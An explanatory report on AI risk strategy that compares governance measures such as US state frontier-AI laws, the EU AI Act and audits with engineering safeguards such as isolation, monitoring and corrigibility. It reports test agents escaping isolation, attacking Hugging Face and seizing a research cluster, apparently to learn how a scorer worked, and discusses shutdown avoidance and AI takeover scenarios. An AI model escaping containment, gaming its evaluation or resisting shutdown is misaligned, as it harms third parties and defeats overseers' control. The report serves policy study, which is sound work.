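# Short-term and long-term strategies for AI risk: governance measures, engineering requirements and how they relate

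## What "short-term" and "long-term" mean for AI risk

Proposals for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two kinds. A short-term measure is a rule or technical safeguard that people can apply to current AI systems with existing methods. A long-term strategy is a plan for systems so much more capable that people may be unable to check their work or reverse their actions. The labels depend on how capable the system is, not on when it arrives. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, including AI research. A plan for it is a long-term strategy whether it arrives in two years or forty.

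Strategies can also be divided into governance measures and engineering requirements. A governance measure is a duty, power or agreement that binds people and organisations, such as an audit law or a treaty. An engineering requirement is a property that a system or its surroundings must have, and that someone can test or argue for. Either kind can be short-term or long-term, which gives a grid with four cells.

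| | Governance measure | Engineering requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-term** | A state law that obliges AI companies to admit independent auditors | Isolation during testing: the system under test cannot reach machines outside the test |
| **Long-term** | An industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement | Corrigibility: a highly capable system does not resist when people shut it down or change its task |

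Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes audit requirements as slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and congressional wrangling. Until such requirements are in place, companies set the terms on which outside evaluators work inside them. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and on 5 November 2026 published a report on the pace of the company's research. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. An audit law could prevent the company from making that decision itself.

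Isolation depends on networks, permissions and software, and an engineer can check it by trying to break out of the isolated system. It already matters, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) calls this the Hugging Face hack, after the AI platform that the agents broke into.

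The long-term examples are less familiar. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposes the pause. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the problem that corrigibility is meant to solve. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leaves the task unfinished. A corrigible system does not tend to avoid shutdown.

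Governance measures and engineering requirements depend on each other. A law can require isolation, and an auditor needs a testable property to check. But a governance measure such as a law fails when people evade it, while an engineering measure such as a sealed test environment fails when something inside finds a gap.

### How the distinction arose

Russell and colleagues drew up their research priorities with participants in a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. The research is divided into a short-term list and a long-term list, and the same four technical problems appear in both. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means making sure the specification is the right one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may dump its dirt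 on the floor and clean it up again. Security is protection against manipulation by outsiders, and control is people's ability to correct a system after it starts running.

The short-term and long-term lists name the same problems but concern different systems. For verification today, Russell and colleagues point to seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification. The long-term counterpart is a system that modifies itself many times in succession. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes such a system hard to verify, because it implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, gain assurance about another formal system much like itself. For control, the short-term case is the handover between a self-driving car and its driver, and the long-term case is corrigibility.

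Two things about the lists look odd a decade later. Russell and colleagues put economics, liability, the law of autonomous weapons and public policy only in the short-term list, which left the long-term governance cell of the grid empty. They also put "containers", closed environments for AI systems that might misbehave, under long-term security, but the Hugging Face hack has since made containment a practical problem for existing systems.

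They argued for starting the long-term work early without relying on a forecast, comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest expense even though the house will probably not burn down.

By 2018 the distinction between short-term and long-term issues had divided people into two groups. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. He traced the presentists to the "AI winter", the period after early predictions of human-level AI had failed, when most researchers turned to narrow applications and came to see talk of anything more ambitious as bad for their reputations. On his account, some futurists want to build general intelligence, while others believe that future lives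 count as much as present ones and focus on AI because it might alter the whole course of civilisation. The latter think AI deserves attention even if such a change is unlikely or far off.

Baum thought the two camps were wasting energy by accusing each other of misdirecting attention. He proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it for society's benefit. The second group could work together on professional norms, safety techniques that apply to any AI, and policy, regardless of which systems worried them most. The proposal is persuasive for shared projects, but it is less helpful to a funder or ministry choosing between two candidates with different agendas for a single post.

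In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also called the split a mistake. They argued that people concerned with the long term have reason to read near-term work, because research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People working on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias could, in turn, use the long-term community's forecasting and contingency planning.

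### Four questions under two labels

Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted to join the two sides. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked whether the sides were well defined in the first place. They compared published definitions and found authors mixing several questions, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage's guide to careers in AI policy defines near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh describe longer-term concerns as "less certain", which is a different matter again. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions:

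- **Capabilities:** does the concern involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the consequences come at once, or much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

Each question has a range of answers. The first two are competing readings of what "near-term" might mean. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the other two have more to do with motive, because some researchers prefer problems they can be sure of while others prefer the largest ones, and these preferences are in tension.

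Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion this causes. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and tractable the problem is to work on today, which the survey could not settle.

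The labels also leave out the lasting effects of present-day AI. Even without becoming more capable, AI can have consequences that last for generations, and these fit neither "current AI, immediate harm" nor "future AI, lasting harm". The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives the example of algorithmic bias, technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies, which together could lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists now.

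New terms do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) used their own terms, "proximate" and "structural" safety, to study African governments' speeches and AI strategies. They cited Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning when they introduced the terms, yet they define structural risks as longer-term and liable to arise as systems become more capable, which ties timing and capability together again. They find that the governments' safety concerns are overwhelmingly proximate ones, such as disinformation, data privacy and cybersecurity. This finding is better evidence of which topics officials raise than of how far ahead they look, because Iluobe and Selvan say that technological dependence, one of their longer-term risks, is building up now.

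AI-aided cyberattack shows how far the four answers can come apart for a single risk.

Judged by capability, AI hacking is both a short-term and a long-term risk. In 2015, Russell and colleagues listed it both as a plausible source of harm from near-future systems and as something that might become extremely effective once AI had advanced much further. The Hugging Face hack confirmed the short-term risk, because the agents that carried it out were 2026 models.

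The timing of the impact depends on what the attackers take. Stolen customer records cause trouble within days. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The theft might take an afternoon, but its main effect would come later, when the thief used the recipe to build something.

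The risks vary just as much in how certain they are. Documented incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems. It is unsettled whether more capable AI will help attackers or defenders more. Russell and colleagues thought the overall direction unclear, though they saw cryptographic reasons to think defenders would have the advantage. The claim that such incidents are early versions of something worse is less certain still. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the hack followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover would. He acknowledges that two escalations were missing, since the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to seize full control. Those are large omissions, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the resemblance proves.

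AI risks vary in extremity, from a nuisance to the fall of a government. Christiano thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Mother Jones reports that the most imminent version of this fear, a government overthrown within about six months, is an outlier even among people who worry about extreme AI risks. The most extreme risk is therefore uncertain but, for those who believe in it, near, whereas "long-term" risks are usually thought of as uncertain and distant.

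Sorting strategies by a system's capability and treating the other three questions separately avoids most of this confusion. Some vagueness remains because capability grows gradually, and because whether people can check a system's work depends on who is checking and what tools they have, as well as on the system.

### Why dates no longer separate the two

For a long time, sorting AI risks by date gave roughly the same result as sorting them by capability. When Baum (2016) described the dispute for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the people most worried about superintelligent machines said these might be decades or centuries away. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his later paper defines near-term AI as AI that exists or that developers could build "within a small number of years", and long-term AI as, especially, advanced AI that could equal or exceed human cognition.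 Because the first definition is based on timing and the second on capability, they overlap if human-level AI is expected within a small number of years, as some forecasters now expect.

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones, defined in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a higher bar, at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This third milestone is the closest of the three to advanced AI, but its requirements are somewhat stricter.

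The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times in 2026, beginning in April with its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the latest revision with his own estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | Not clearly stated at the time |
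| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
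| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" | Collective action to slow down would lengthen it |

Lifland and colleagues drew on many sources for the November revision, and the METR report was the biggest single one. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues projected the new figures forward in several ways. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A simpler projection, based on employees' reports of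 how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from one company. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry, that the modelling may contain errors, and that self-reports may be too optimistic. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence-explosion scenario who says the METR report "is missing too much". The people making the most alarming forecasts also belong to a small professional circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

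Even a reader who rejects every number in the table has reason to stop sorting strategies by date, because forecasts can change substantially within months. Halstead's forecast in August left a one-in-five chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after January 2035. Three months later, he put his name to a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The same plan for governing a Superhuman AI Researcher could have counted as long-term in the summer and short-term by the autumn.

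The conditions in the last column matter as much as the dates. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but Lifland and colleagues recommend slowing it. If governments or companies took that advice, the dates would move. When advanced AI arrives depends partly on policy, so its arrival date is a poor basis for deciding which policies count as urgent.

Mowshowitz writes that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. An audit regime that first takes effect in 2029 would have the first problem, and a one-year emergency pause with nothing prepared to follow it would have the second.

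## Short-term governance: disclosure, audits and penalties

By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because the companies they cover will run their models in those states and nationwide.

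Most of these rules require companies to disclose information. A few require an outside audit, and fewer still let an official block a model. If a company finds that its new model can give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, a disclosure rule requires it to publish a summary of the finding, but it can release the model the same day if its own procedures allow. An auditor would check, probably months later, whether the company had followed those procedures, and only an official with the power to block the model could keep it off the market.

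### Who the laws cover

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, except for parts of the Illinois law that take effect a year later.

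The key definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, reappear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry most of the duties, but smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in all three laws, however, cover only large developers.

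The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the company's revenue. A model large enough to fall under the state laws is therefore also presumed to be in the EU's stricter tier if the company sells it there.

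| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Model duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
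| **New York RAISE Act** | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Takes effect 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **White House Accord** | Signed September 2026, voluntary | None | Independent auditor or evaluator | None |

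### What a developer must write and publish

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring software and a scam that costs its victims a few million dollars both fall outside this definition. The laws are short-term measures that address harms people used to classify as long-term.

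A large developer must first write a safety framework and publish it on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. New York requires a description "in detail", a phrase that California and Illinois do not use. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

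When a new model is ready, the company assesses it under the framework. It publishes a transparency report on or before the day of release. The report states the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, meets this requirement if it contains the same information. Every three months, the company also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

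In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

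The AI Act states these extra duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that does not sign must show this by other means. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework much like the American ones and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These reports give the regulator more detail than the summaries that American law requires companies to publish.

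Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU law with California's and New York's laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. This fairly describes the routine work, although the European Commission also has powers that no US state has.

In 2026 the EU delayed a different part of the Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, so a frontier developer gains time only if it also sells high-risk systems.

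### What counts as an incident

Press coverage of the state laws has focused on their reporting deadlines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), for example, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. California's period starts when the company discovers the incident, while in New York and Illinois it can start before the company is sure an incident happened, once it knows enough to reasonably believe one did. In all three states, a company that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

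The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and the definition is narrow. The states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

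As far as is publicly known, the Hugging Face hack injured nobody and did not cause a billion dollars of damage. California's law would therefore have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. Lawyers could argue either way about whether they did, because the agents were undergoing an evaluation at the time. So an AI system can break out of its test environment and attack another company without clearly triggering a duty to tell the state.

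The same gap exists for theft of weights. If a foreign government stole a model's weights without hurting anyone, none of the three states would require a report under this heading. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. It treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

Employees may report information to officials that their company is not required to disclose. California and Illinois forbid a developer to punish a "covered employee" who reports a substantial danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Under its whistleblower rules, California counts the theft of model weights as an incident even when the only harm is to property. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk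 of critical incidents, so a chip engineer who overhears something alarming has to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's Act contains no whistleblower section.

### Who checks the company's account

California relies on companies' own accounts, whistleblowers and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York has begun to go further. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The governor also opened a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the centre will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could become a useful check,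 but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it their unreleased models.

Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must show competence in the safety of frontier models. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls.

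An auditor can therefore find that a company fully followed its framework without judging whether its models are safe. Under a comparable inspection, a restaurant could pass by cooking chicken at the temperature in its own manual, even if that temperature is too low.

The Illinois Act only partly protects auditors' independence. It bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still picks and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require it to change auditors after a few years, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has some reason to be lenient. A state could avoid this problem by choosing the auditor itself and recovering the cost from the company.

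Redactions are another weakness. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The company publishes the auditor's report with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials who ask for a copy get a redacted one. Because trade secrets are a permitted ground for redaction, Illinois's law lets a company withhold evidence from the public as proprietary, as Anthropic did with the METR report. The company must still describe the nature of each redaction, justify it and keep the original for at least five years.

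The White House Accord, which President Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, also provides for outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: each company runs internal controls on its models, has an internal team check them, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The companies will meet to agree on standards, but the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

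The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's wording, under which auditors will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, as it does under the Illinois law. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company can drop its auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking its promise.

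The federal government can also review models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for vetting the national-security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month beforehand, Newsday (2026) reported. Three months later, a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework for these reviews, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). An unpublished review may well catch a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot judge whether it does.

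The Commission has the strongest position of any of these reviewers. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, so the developer does not choose the evaluator.

### Fines and the power to stop a model

A large developer breaks the state laws if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. In Illinois, skipping the audit is also a breach. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties for these breaches. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

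The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, New York's top penalty of $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, while the EU's ceiling of 3% would be $600 million. Repeated violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would cost a company more than the fine. But if releasing a model two months early is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a penalty on New York's scale will not determine when the company releases it.

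None of the three states expressly empowers officials to hold back a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement lists only owners, addresses and contact people, and contains nothing about safety. In Illinois the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

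If the Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can also ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, so in practice this power applies mainly to models already on sale. The nearest American equivalent is a pending federal bill, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order.

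### One developer's calendar

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and sells its models in the EU and all three states. It released one model in early 2025, still sells it, and plans to release another in March 2027. Each model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells a hiring tool built on the older model.

| Date | Duty | Where | Type |
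|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, already due | Maintain a public framework, send quarterly summaries on internal use, report incidents within 15 days | California | Disclosure |
| By 1 January 2027 | Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York | Disclosure, formally a condition of operating |
| By 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Illinois | Disclosure, formally a condition of operating |
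| From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, send quarterly summaries, report incidents within 72 hours | New York | Disclosure |
| From 1 January 2027 | Send quarterly summaries, report incidents within 72 hours | Illinois | Disclosure |
| March 2027 | Publish a transparency report on or before the new model's release | All three states | Disclosure |
| March 2027 | Test the new model, reduce its risks and report on it to the AI Office | EU | Disclosure and outside check; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
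| 2 August 2027 | Bring the early-2025 model up to the same standard | EU | Disclosure and outside check; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet the high-risk rules for the hiring tool | EU | Condition of sale, mostly self-assessed |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework that meets Illinois's terms | Illinois | Disclosure |
| From 1 January 2028 | Hire an independent auditor each year | Illinois | Outside check |
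| Within 30 days of each audit report | Publish a summary and the redacted report | Illinois | Disclosure |

One framework could probably serve all three states, since they require it to cover nearly the same subjects. The early-2025 model has until August 2027 to comply because the EU gave models on the market before 2 August 2025 two extra years.

Most of the Illinois provisions start in 2027, but the framework and audit provisions start in 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. In March 2027 the developer must therefore summarise, for Illinois, the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois will not require for another nine months. The developer should still have assessments to summarise, because California and New York will already require a framework.

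Had the company also signed the White House Accord, its calendar would look the same, since the accord's published commitments carry no dates.

### Where the rules break

The weakest point in the American laws is that each company writes the rules it must obey. Legislators listed the subjects that a framework has to cover but set no threshold and prescribed no safeguard. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to breach than a promise to stop at a low level of danger.

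A company can also change its framework. If a new model is about to cross a threshold, the company may raise the threshold and publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. The model could be on sale before the justification appears, although the company would have to summarise the risk assessment in its transparency report by release day. The state laws leave developers almost entirely free to set their own thresholds.

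There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because lawmakers know less than developers about which tests are informative, and a fixed test might be out of date within a year. New York's and California's legislatures noted that major developers already wrote frameworks voluntarily but that not all disclosed enough. Making these frameworks binding makes lying about them punishable and gives employees and journalists something to compare with a company's conduct. This approach works much better on a careless company than on one that has decided to take the risk.

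Models that companies use only internally get less scrutiny than models they sell. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report. The state receives a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of the risks, though in California the company can choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from open-records laws, so the public does not see them. In the EU, the duties apply to models that a company places on the market, which generally excludes models used only for internal work.

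This gap matters most for advanced AI, because recursive self-improvement would begin with models doing research inside the company. A company could use a model for months to build its successor before having to publish anything about either. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, checks that are done only at public release happen when oversight is hardest.

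There is almost no record of enforcement so far. California's law has been in force for eleven months with no publicly known fine, which could mean that companies comply, that the state has not looked closely or that the law's definitions cover very little. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. A spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

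The first official figures will also be limited. California must publish anonymised, aggregated information on incident reports each year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the legal definitions of a frontier model and its developers, which will show whether officials think the 10²⁶ threshold still covers the right models.

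Illinois's Act requires frontier developers to hire an auditor from January 2028. That is late by the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, and developers then have 30 days to publish, so the public may not read an audit until late 2028 or early 2029.

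## Short-term engineering: testing, isolation, monitoring and security

Engineers cannot directly test a system against a legal duty as broad as the EU's requirement to reduce systemic risk. A phrase such as "mitigate serious risk" does not specify which system it covers, which harm it means or how much risk may remain. Someone has to turn it into a specification that states what property the system must have, how to measure it, the test conditions and what result counts as a pass.

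### From a legal duty to a pass mark

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 people from 13 countries helped to write. The report explains how to manage the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It pairs ten hazards with ten principles and gives examples of practices for each. One hazard is that an agent can get around the override, so nobody can stop a harmful action. The matching principle is interruptibility, and the practices include a kill switch that runs outside the agent's control.

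Few of the practices are specified in numbers, so engineers have to work out the remaining details. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and most of the EU law they cite concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

If a developer's risk assessment finds that an agent under test might attack outside computers, the developer could require that the test environment have no route, direct or through another service, to any outside machine. To check this, it could give testers full control of one machine inside the environment and two weeks to try to reach an outside machine. The environment would pass if they made no outside connection and every attempt raised an alert within five minutes. These numbers are choices, but stating them lets a regulator dispute them, for example by arguing that two weeks is too short.

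A system can also meet its specification and still be unsafe, a problem Russell and colleagues called validity. Before July 2026, OpenAI's rule for many of its tests was that agents had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared internal service that did. In its technical report on the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI says it now bars high-risk work from "direct or transitive" access, which closes the gap in both the rule and the network.

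The table applies the same method to six common safeguards. The pass marks are illustrative because neither the state laws nor the AI Act itself sets any.

| Safeguard | What engineers measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability tests before use** | Share of dangerous tasks the model completes at full effort with its filters off | A score below the danger threshold, on tasks that people have confirmed are solvable |
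| **Isolation** | Connections between the test environment and anything outside it | No unapproved connection, even when testers control a machine inside |
| **Limits on permissions** | The gap between what an agent can do and what its task needs | The system refuses every action that is not on the task's list |
| **Monitoring** | Runs covered, violations caught, false alarms and delay | All runs covered, and 99% of planted violations flagged within five minutes |
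| **Protection of weights** | Number of copies, who can read them, and how far a hired attack team gets | A complete inventory, and no copy taken in a month-long exercise |
| **Incident response** | Time from the first violation to an alert, and from the alert to a full stop | Staff stop all affected runs within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill |

### Three failures in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that protect its products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got past the isolation, compromised parts of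 Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and by 19 July had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The totals are good evidence of the scale of the attack, but the investigators did not check OpenAI's account of its own response.

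OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, according to the result quoted in Willison (2026). In each incident, the model was looking for a hidden piece of data in a practice hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that third parties had misconfigured the test environments. The models reached the real systems of three organisations.

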